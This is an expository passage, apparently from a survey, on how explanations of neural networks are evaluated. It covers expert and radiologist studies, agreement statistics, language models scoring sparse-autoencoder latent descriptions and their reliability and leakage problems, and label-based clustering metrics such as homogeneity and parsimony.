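People can also predict the activity of a single unit inside a model. In a typical test on vision models, a participant sees some images that activate a unit strongly and some that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Borowski and colleagues found that participants chose correctly more often after seeing natural images than after seeing synthetic images designed to activate the unit.

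*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used this approach to test whether units had become easier to understand as vision models grew, and found that scale alone had not helped. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is mainly useful as history. It also leaves open whether researchers can make units clearer by training for clarity, as the work on sparse models attempts.

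In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the numerical representations that a medical search engine uses to match questions with documents. A language model then described each latent, for example as responding to texts about bone tissue and bone regeneration. Five medical experts each read 30 descriptions, each paired with a passage, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether the latent would be active on that passage. The latent was active in half of the pairs.

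The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct yes-or-no answers. Taken together, the experts classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the latent was active on a passage where the experts expected it to be inactive, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow.

These figures probably overstate how well the descriptions work in general:

- Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 latents from the 60 with the highest automated scores. Their main autoencoder had 2,379 latents active often enough to score, so 60 would be about the top 2.5%.
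- With only 30 passages, a 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from about 74% to 97%.
- Averaging five people's ratings cancels some of their individual mistakes. A single clinician would probably do worse.
- In the automated version of the task, a latent counted as active only if it was among the 20 strongest on the passage. If the experts' version used the same rule, it left out weakly active cases, which are usually harder.

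For comparison, a language model doing a similar task on latents from across the main autoencoder reached an average correlation of 0.44. The experts had an easier set of latents, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.81 doesn't show that they are better judges. The study does show that the best descriptions make sense to people with medical training. Bouchacourt and Brison work for Doctolib, a health technology company, and the five clinicians they thank for reviewing the descriptions work with the company. An independent panel and a random sample of latents would make the result more convincing.

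### Radiologists and heatmaps

Radiologists have taken part in several studies of explanations because heatmaps are common in medical imaging and doctors can say where a disease is visible. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well seven heatmap methods located ten common conditions, and compared the results with a benchmark set by radiologists. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that every method consistently did worse than the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complex shapes, and that its heatmaps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

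These results show that a doctor should not use such a heatmap to outline a disease, but not how faithful the heatmaps were. If a model detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tube and miss the area the radiologist marked.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases, from MRI scans. It classified about 95% of scans correctly. They also asked seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience to mark what they considered relevant on five scans, then say what they thought of the model's heatmaps for the same scans.

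None of the seven agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas, and a common complaint was that they were "very broad and generic". Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. All seven saw the heatmaps, so the study can't show how much they would have trusted the model's predictions without them.

The radiologists also disagreed about which areas mattered, so a heatmap's score could depend heavily on whose markings it was compared with. On one scan, 80% of the heatmap's weight fell inside the region a senior radiologist had marked as the reference, but the share inside the seven participants' own markings ranged from 0% to 84%.

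Abbaspour Onari and colleagues argue that human explanations should not be the standard for a model's explanations, since doctors and models rely on different knowledge. This is a good reason not to treat the radiologists' complaints as proof that the heatmaps were unfaithful. But the heatmaps also did badly on a test that used no human opinion. Blurring the most highlighted areas first had almost the same effect on the predicted probability as blurring the least highlighted first, with an average difference of 0.002. This test has limits too, because blurring may leave enough of a bright muscle visible for the model to recognise it. Still, neither the radiologists' judgements nor the blurring test gave a reason to rely on these heatmaps.

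### How experts inspect latents

Unlike with doctors, nobody can mark the correct answer in advance for experts who study a model's internals. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched three interpretability researchers check 16,384 latents from one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each latent came with examples of text that activated it, descriptions by three language models, and three automated scores for each description.

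The researchers first compared pairs of similar latents side by side, then judged whether the descriptions of individual latents fitted the examples. When a description failed, they decided whether it had missed a spelling pattern or the context, or whether the latent was too noisy to describe coherently. Each researcher labelled 138 to 168 pairs or latents by hand in about two hours. Classifiers trained on these labels then labelled the rest.

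Comparing two latents side by side revealed a fault that was hard to see in either one alone. One latent was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while the other was active only on "state". Each had a reasonable description, but together they showed that the first covered words beginning with "sta" except "state", the same kind of arbitrary exception as in absorption. An automated score for the first latent would probably not reflect this exception, because the score uses random examples of text where the latent is inactive, and few of these would contain "state".

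One of the three experts ignored the automated scores, another said they had little influence, and the third sometimes checked them but never changed a judgement as a result. To see how this affected the results, Kim and colleagues compared several sets of labels with reference labels for 233 latents. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms in each category and weights all categories equally.

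| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on scores and similarity, without an expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, including labels filled in by a classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Labels filled in by a classifier only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts were much better than the thresholds at finding noisy latents. In their sessions, they identified 67% to 87% of them, while the thresholds identified 10% and classed 58% as well explained. But the experts were also stricter, and recognised 55% to 75% of the well-explained latents, compared with 84% for the thresholds.

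Combining the experts' sessions raised the result from about 0.4 to 0.62, mostly because it replaced the classifiers' labels with hand labels. Every latent in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert. Better judgement contributed little, as majority voting corrected a net total of only nine labels. The reference labels are also uncertain, because one of the paper's authors decided them after reading a language model's reasons. The comparison therefore shows that the experts' hand labels were closer to that author's judgement than the automated thresholds were, but not that the hand labels were right.

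The order in which the experts read the evidence also mattered. One expert read the descriptions before the examples. For one latent, this expert saw the description "missing", found few matching examples and rejected the description, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label. The same expert reversed two other labels in this way. The other two experts studied the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in those experts' work.

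### Measuring agreement between judges

If judges disagree about the same explanations, their average may depend heavily on who took part. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same answer, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two experts judge whether 50 latents are well explained:

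| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| A says no | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, so pₒ is 0.70. A says yes 70% of the time and B 60%, so by chance they would both say yes 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and both say no 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. That makes pₑ 0.54, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Much of the experts' 70% agreement could therefore be due to chance.

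Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything receives the same label. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers to rate explanations of 40 latents without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. Their ratings, converted to two categories, agreed with the automated score 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. If half the explanations passed, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. If 90% passed, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.72. Readers therefore need the full table of labels as well as the percentage.

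The three experts in the DECODE study had kappas between 0.48 and 0.66, which Kim and colleagues describe as moderate to substantial agreement. But each pair of experts had hand-labelled only 16 to 25 latents in common. If the kappas come from those labels, one or two changed answers could shift them noticeably. A single kappa also can't show why experts disagree. These experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be when separating well-explained latents from noisy ones, which clearer instructions might have fixed.

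Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious. A weighted version can count ratings of 1 and 4 on a four-point scale as a worse disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. A high value in any version is evidence of reliability, not validity. Two radiologists with the same training may agree perfectly about which parts of an image a model should use, and both be wrong about which parts it does use.

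### Few judges, selected examples and prior beliefs

Most studies with experts are small because experts are expensive. The myopathy study had seven participants, the medical search study had five, and the latents study had three. A study this small can show that something is badly wrong, as when all seven radiologists distrust a model, but it can't reliably distinguish between two methods of similar quality.

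Researchers also tend to show judges the better examples. An average over high-scoring latents is weak evidence about the thousands that nobody selected. A random sample avoids this problem, and sampling across the full score range can also show whether people agree with the low scores.

The hardest problem to fix is that people like explanations that match what they already believe. A doctor who expects a disease in one muscle may approve a heatmap that marks that muscle, even if the model used something else. Asking people to value faithfulness doesn't solve this, because wanting a faithful explanation doesn't enable someone to recognise one. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 properties of explanations on a five-point scale. Faithfulness came first, at 4.31, while agreement with prior knowledge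 scored 3.46 and compactness 3.22. But the participants were rating properties described in words, and didn't have to detect them in an actual explanation.

Supporters of human studies reply that people are the intended users of explanations. A perfectly faithful account that no doctor can read doesn't help in a clinic, and no formula can prove that a doctor will understand it. This is a strong argument for testing usefulness with people, but it doesn't make their ratings evidence of faithfulness or their satisfaction a good measure of usefulness. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's full formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. A study of usefulness should therefore measure decisions, include cases where the model is wrong, and compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the prediction.

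The right test also depends on what the user is trying to do. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, faithfulness scored 4.66 for people auditing a model, compared with 3.60 for ease of understanding. For people learning what a system can do, ease of understanding tied for first at 4.24, slightly ahead of faithfulness at 4.10. An easy-to-read explanation is of little use to an auditor who can't tell whether it is accurate, but a new user may reasonably accept a simplified account.

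## Language models used as judges

The three experts in the DECODE study each took about two hours to label around 150 latents or pairs. At that speed, one person would need about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to check a dictionary of a million latents. Some dictionaries now have several million. Researchers therefore use language models to write and score descriptions of latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that writing a million descriptions this way would cost about $200.

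The method predates these large dictionaries. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed it for ordinary neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

### From activity to a score

The pipeline has three steps:

1. **Collect text.** The researcher runs the model and its autoencoder on a large body of text and records where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 15% were never active on this text, so the pipeline could not describe them.
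2. **Write a description.** A language model receives extracts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and summarises what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 extracts of 32 tokens each. One description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
3. **Test the description.** A language model receives the description and a set of extracts, but not the latent's activity, and predicts where the latent is active. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

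The choice of extracts in the second step affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the extracts with the strongest activity, the descriptions were short and specific but missed many weaker cases. Extracts from the whole range of activity gave descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Four versions of the test are common:

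| Score | What the judging model does | How researchers compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the latent is active on every token | Correlation between predicted and real activity; 0 is chance |
| Detection | Says whether the latent is active anywhere in an extract | Accuracy, or area under the curve (AUC); 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens in an extract are ones that activate the latent | Accuracy or AUC; 0.5 is chance |
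| Purity | Rates from 0 to 2 how well an extract fits the description | Average precision; 1 is perfect |

**Simulation** scores a prediction on its pattern, regardless of scale. Suppose a latent's activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 8 and 0. The prediction 0, 0, 4, 0 has a correlation of 1 with that activity. The prediction 0, 4, 4, 0 has a correlation of 0.58 because it wrongly predicts activity on the second token.

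**Detection** tests whether the description identifies the right kind of text, and **fuzzing** tests whether it identifies the right tokens. Both need only yes-or-no answers. The AUC is the probability that the judging model rates a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is "the word bank". Fuzzing may score this description highly because the marked word is correct, but detection should score it lower if the inactive extracts include texts about money. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both for this reason.

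**Purity** comes from *FADE* (2025), which combined it with three other measures and warned that a single measure often gives an incomplete or misleading picture. The researcher sorts the extracts by the latent's activity, highest first, and checks whether those that fit the description come first. Suppose only the first, second and fourth of five extracts fit. At each fitting extract, the researcher computes the share of extracts so far that fit, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Purity is the mean of these shares, called the average precision, which is about 0.92 here. It is unrelated to cluster purity, which compares groups with labels that people supplied.

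Simulation costs the most because it needs a prediction for every token. For 100,000 latents with 100 extracts each, Paulo and colleagues estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation, all with Llama 3.1 70B. Scoring a description cost much more than writing it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also used 100 extracts, 50 active and 50 random, for each of detection, fuzzing and purity.

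All four scores concern the text that activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed intervention scoring, which activates the latent and tests whether a description fits the text that the model then writes. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it than latents with high ones. A low score on the usual tests can therefore mean that the researcher described the latent's inputs when they should have described its effects.

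### Agreement with people

A language model can replace human judges only if its judgements are similar to theirs. In 2023 this was doubtful for simulation. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that the language model's predictions in Bills and colleagues' work were still worse than people's. Later studies are more favourable.

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well 81 descriptions fitted the activity in 700 extracts. The rank correlation between the descriptions' human ratings and their automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

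People and models agreed more closely when they did exactly the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the word-intrusion test to latents. The judge sees five extracts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 latents, the human judges averaged 65%, and their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The judge never sees a description, so a poor description can't lower the score of a clear latent.

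The human judges were Paulo and Belrose, who saw only 10 to 20 sets of extracts per latent on average. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two judges' results correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. The humans usually found the latents easier than Claude did, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for a person to see.

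Two studies compared language models with human judges on 100 latents each. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) asked three graduate students to match descriptions with sets of text, and tested whether a language model could replace each student in turn. The model passed for all three, but the test allowed it to do slightly worse than the student it replaced because it costs less. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings by people and GPT-4o usually differed by less than 2 points on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two judges who gave nearly every latent a 4 or a 5 would also usually differ by less than 2 points, even if they never agreed on which latents were better.

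Liu and colleagues compared an automated score with two researchers' ratings of 40 latents. They deliberately included latents with low, middle and high scores, so the close agreement does not come only from easy cases. The two researchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 with each other.

Agreement also depends on what the model judges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared model and human judgments of circuit explanations. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the explanation identified the task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the plans, so the model may not be the only source of disagreement.

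These studies support using models in place of people when both would work from the same extracts and descriptions. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, which human ratings can't show either.

### Repeating the measurement

A judge can agree with people and still give a latent a different score the next time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested all four scores on autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They kept the judging model, Gemini Flash, fixed and varied four other parts of the pipeline, one at a time:

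- the body of text (general web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub);
- the random draw of active extracts from the same body of text;
- the model that wrote the descriptions (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the description, with its meaning unchanged.

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares lasting differences between latents with changes in the scores of individual latents:

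ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which means three-quarters of the variation comes from the latents and a quarter from the pipeline. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

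| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, so these scores depend mainly on the description's meaning. But every score was unreliable across random draws. For simulation and purity, a latent's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next.

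This instability matters most to researchers who pick the best latents for further study. In a group of 250 latents, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 latents on average. The top-ten lists from two draws overlapped by about that much or less for simulation, detection and purity. This instability was not visible in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four bodies of text, although the scores of individual latents changed considerably.

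Pipeline choices also affect comparisons between types of autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated that the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the total variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. Combining four sources makes this result more likely, but sometimes a single source accounted for more than the type of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Which type appeared best also depended on the score. Two types that differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

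Some of the instability may reflect real differences between datasets, since a latent that responds to computer code should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. Such differences can't explain why scores change between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, or between two draws from the same text. A low ICC can also occur when the latents are all of similar quality, because even a little noise will then change their order. The study used one judging model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 latents per condition.

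Fuzzing is the hardest case to interpret. It was unreliable under all four changes, yet its correlation with people's ratings, 0.69, was the highest in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A mostly noisy score can't correlate that strongly with anything, so fuzzing was probably more reliable in that study, perhaps because its descriptions varied more in quality or because it used more extracts per latent. Researchers therefore can't assume either result applies to a new pipeline.

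Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with several random draws before comparing autoencoders. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top latents overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance.

### Scoring without the description

Automated scoring is based on the assumption that the judging model succeeds because the description is good. In the October preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether a simple rule could succeed without any description.

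Chen used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores for latents. The results covered 500 random latents from GPT-2 small in 1,001 runs, each with 20 active extracts and 5 inactive ones. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active extracts a judge accepts and the share of inactive extracts it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

The language models that Neuronpedia had used as judges scored 0.838, while a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979.

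The rule works because of how the software prepared the extracts. It cut each active extract to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so in 91.3% of them the peak fell on the ninth token. It then marked the active tokens, which nearly always included the ninth. In the inactive extracts it marked an arbitrary set of positions, which almost never included the ninth.

The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the results. If the marks in the inactive extracts were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. That is still above the judges' average, but the rule would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Inactive extracts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9, so another rule, which counts the marks, scored 0.969 regardless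 of their positions.

Chen did not show that the language models used either clue. For the first 50 latents, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 of the extracts each of three judges saw, and the judges rarely made the same mistake. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active extracts without a mark in the middle, and rejected all 5 inactive extracts that had one. The evidence on counting marks is less clear, because judges did somewhat better on latents where the counting rule also did well. This could mean that they used the clue or that some latents have clearer activity. So the judges may have read every description properly, but a score of 0.838 can't show this when a rule that ignores the description scores higher.

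Other pipelines had different faults. Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' software, marked the same position in every inactive extract, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi also took 10 of the 50 active extracts in each test from the set already shown to the describing model. OpenAI's files for simulation list the five sequences with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity on only those five gave a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 did not receive the sequences in that order.

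Chen proposes reporting two baselines with every score. One is the best result from any rule that ignores both the description and the words of the extract. The other is the judge's result with a shuffled description, one taken from a different latent. A score is evidence for the description only if it beats the first baseline and falls to that level or lower with a shuffled description. The shuffled description is useful even when nobody has noticed a clue in the data, because a judge that relies on one will still score well with the wrong description.

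To test this, Chen cut new 64-token extracts at random places, so that the peak could fall anywhere in an extract, and computed simulation scores for 49 latents. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers.

| Predictor | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Jev with the correct description | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the correct description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled description | 0.019 |
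| Best single position for all latents | 0.015 |
| Jev with a shuffled description | 0.013 |

Both models clearly used the descriptions. Jev's score had been 0.478 on Neuronpedia's extracts for the same latents, so those extracts may have inflated it, though the two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive text. The order of the latents changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets. Chen found no clear evidence that the clues had changed which latents scored best. The new extracts test only simulation. Chen also worked out how to place marks in fuzzing tests without giving clues, but did not build such a test.

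### High scores for untrained models

A judge that reads every description correctly may still give high scores to latents that reveal nothing the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found this with several kinds of randomised copies of Pythia models, including one that kept the trained model's numerical representations of words and one taken from the start of training. For each autoencoder, they scored 100 latents, mostly by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

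One possible explanation is that the pattern comes from the text. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible properties, of which only a few are present at once, and D turns each property into a pattern of numbers. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The patterns have changed, but z still has the same few properties, so an autoencoder can find latents for those properties even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication, and in small experiments random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not say which effect matters more in language models.

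The researchers also suggest using entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity is spread across tokens. A latent that is active only on "dog" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds to many words for animals has higher entropy. Entropy separated the later layers of trained models from those of randomised ones, but it can't replace the automated score, because it was also high when the researchers fed the model noise. A latent with high entropy and an accurate description is better evidence of learning than one with only an accurate description.

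In the study by Paulo and colleagues, intervention scores differed between a trained autoencoder and a randomly initialised one. But the language model was trained in both cases, so this control tests whether the autoencoder has learned anything, not whether the language model has.

### Text that fits but does not activate the latent

The usual tests can also miss gaps in a latent's coverage. In the DECODE study, for example, one latent responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state".

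Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such gaps directly. They give a language model 15 extracts that activate a latent and ask it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. They leave automated descriptions of the latent out of the prompt. In early trials, adding them made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many of the descriptions were too general.

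In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, because a latent that responds to 80% of similar texts would still fail to respond to at least five out of ten about 3% of the time, but chance would almost never produce a sensitivity of 0.2 or less in such a latent. Latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores mostly looked easy to understand when the researchers inspected them, so the judge probably scored them wrongly.

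The language model's texts might have failed to activate a latent because they were not similar enough to its real examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of the failed texts, mixed with real examples and with texts written for other latents. People rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of extracts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated".

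The study left out latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding to shortened text. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries and may have favoured simple ones. Among the remaining latents, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in seven types of autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries get higher automated interpretability scores, so a researcher who chose a dictionary by those scores alone could end up with latents that more often fail to respond to the kind of text they seem to detect.

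## Agreement with labels: homogeneity, purity and overlap

Some datasets come with labels attached by people, such as the species of a bird, the colour of its wings or the outline of a tumour. Researchers can use these labels to score an explanation or an internal unit without asking a person or a language model to judge it. For example, a latent scores well if it is active on the photographs that annotators marked "striped wings" and on few others. Once the labels exist, the scores take little effort to compute, and other researchers can reproduce them. But they measure agreement with the annotators, and a model may have learned to sort the same images differently.

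### Homogeneity and cluster completeness

Suppose a researcher sorts images into groups by the activity they produce in one layer of a model. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, gave two scores for comparing such groups with labelled classes:

homogeneity = 1 − H(class | group) / H(class)

cluster completeness = 1 − H(group | class) / H(group)

H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(class) is the uncertainty about a random image's class, and H(class | group) is what remains once the researcher knows its group. Homogeneity is therefore the share of the uncertainty that knowing the group removes. It is 1 when every group contains a single class. Cluster completeness is 1 when every class stays within a single group. It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. Rosenberg and Hirschberg combine homogeneity (h) and cluster completeness (c) with the harmonic mean,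 2hc/(h + c), which is low if either score is low.

For example, a clustering of eight images, four of birds and four of cars, might put three birds and a car in one group and a bird and three cars in the other. H(class) is 1 bit, because the classes are equally common. The uncertainty about class within each group is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits, so homogeneity is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Cluster completeness is also 0.19, because the groups and the classes have the same sizes.

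If each image instead has its own group, homogeneity rises to 1 because no group mixes classes. H(group) is 3 bits because there are eight equally likely groups. Knowing an image's class still leaves four possible groups, so H(group | class) is 2 bits. Cluster completeness is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

| Grouping | Homogeneity | Cluster completeness | Harmonic mean | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
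| One group of eight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two groups, split 3–1 and 1–3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Four pairs, two of them mixed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Eight single images | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Birds in one group, cars in the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Putting each of the eight images in its own group is useless, because it doesn't show which images the model treats alike. Yet this grouping scores higher than the two mixed groups on homogeneity, completeness and their harmonic mean. Completeness should penalise the splitting, but its denominator, H(group), grows with the number of groups, which offsets much of the penalty.

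Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, proves that splitting groups can never lower homogeneity. The last column of the table shows the replacement for completeness that the paper proposes, called parsimony:

parsimony = 1 − H(group | class) / (log₂ N − H(class))

N is the number of examples. The denominator is the same for every grouping of a dataset, so splitting a group can never raise parsimony. Tiffeau-Mayer recommends reporting homogeneity and parsimony side by side, because any single number that combines them fixes their relative weight.

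Parsimony relies on the assumption, stated by Tiffeau-Mayer, that the classes capture all the meaningful structure in the data. This is doubtful for neural networks. If sparrows and eagles are both labeled only "bird", a layer that separates them scores lower on parsimony, even though the distinction is real.

Older scores have similar problems. Purity, the share of examples that belong to the most common class in their group, is 0.75 for the two mixed groups and 1 for the single images. The Rand index is the share of pairs that are either in the same group and the same class or in different groups and different classes. It is 16/28, or 0.57, for both groupings. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for the agreement expected from random groups of the same sizes, is 0.125 for the two mixed groups and 0 for the single images.

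The inflation appears even when the groups are random. In the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* assigns random classes to 1,000 examples, then sorts them at random into between 2 and 100 groups. The harmonic mean rose with the number of groups, while the adjusted scores stayed near zero. Unadjusted scores are therefore a poor way to compare models, layers or dictionaries with different numbers of units.

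### Homogeneity as a score for a model's concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then works out the species from those predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a version that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. To check whether the lists matched the labels, they introduced the concept alignment score:

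1. For one concept, collect the model's lists of numbers for all the test examples.
2. Sort the examples into groups with similar lists.
3. Compute the homogeneity of the groups, using the concept's labels as the classes.
4. Repeat with different numbers of groups, from two up to the number of examples, and average the results over all concepts.

Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of how many groups to use, but it also includes groupings so fine that almost any representation would score well. The finest grouping, with one example per group, scores 1 whatever the model has learned. A score of 0.7 therefore means little by itself. A fair comparison between two models requires the same test examples and the same range of group sizes, and scoring a random representation would show how much of the score doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

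Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that a concept with high homogeneity can be trusted as a faithful representation, by which they mean faithful to the labels. A model could represent "red wings" exactly as the annotators do and still give it almost no weight when predicting the species.

### Matching single units to labels

Homogeneity requires every example to belong to exactly one group. But one photograph can activate dozens of latents or neurons, so researchers usually compare units with labels one at a time.

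Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the outlines for each concept:

overlap = area in both / area in either

Network Dissection added up the areas of intersection and of union over the whole dataset before dividing one by the other. It counted a unit as a detector for the concept it overlapped most, provided that overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 100 patches, and 8 of them are among the 100 patches labelled "lamp", its overlap is 8/192, or about 0.042, which is enough to count it as a lamp detector if no other concept overlaps it more.

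The team also used a random rotation to mix a layer's units together. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, but fewer units matched a concept afterward. The overlap score therefore depends on how a layer divides its information among units, and a layer can contain a concept that no single unit detects.

Research on disentanglement has a similar aim. A representation is disentangled if its units separately track the factors that vary in the data, such as an object's colour, size and position. Researchers mostly measure this on artificial images, where they set the factors themselves and so have perfect labels. But they disagree about the definition. The mutual information gap measures how much more the best unit reveals about a factor than the second-best unit. Modularity measures whether each unit responds to only one factor. If two units track size equally well and track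 nothing else, modularity is perfect, but the gap for size is zero.

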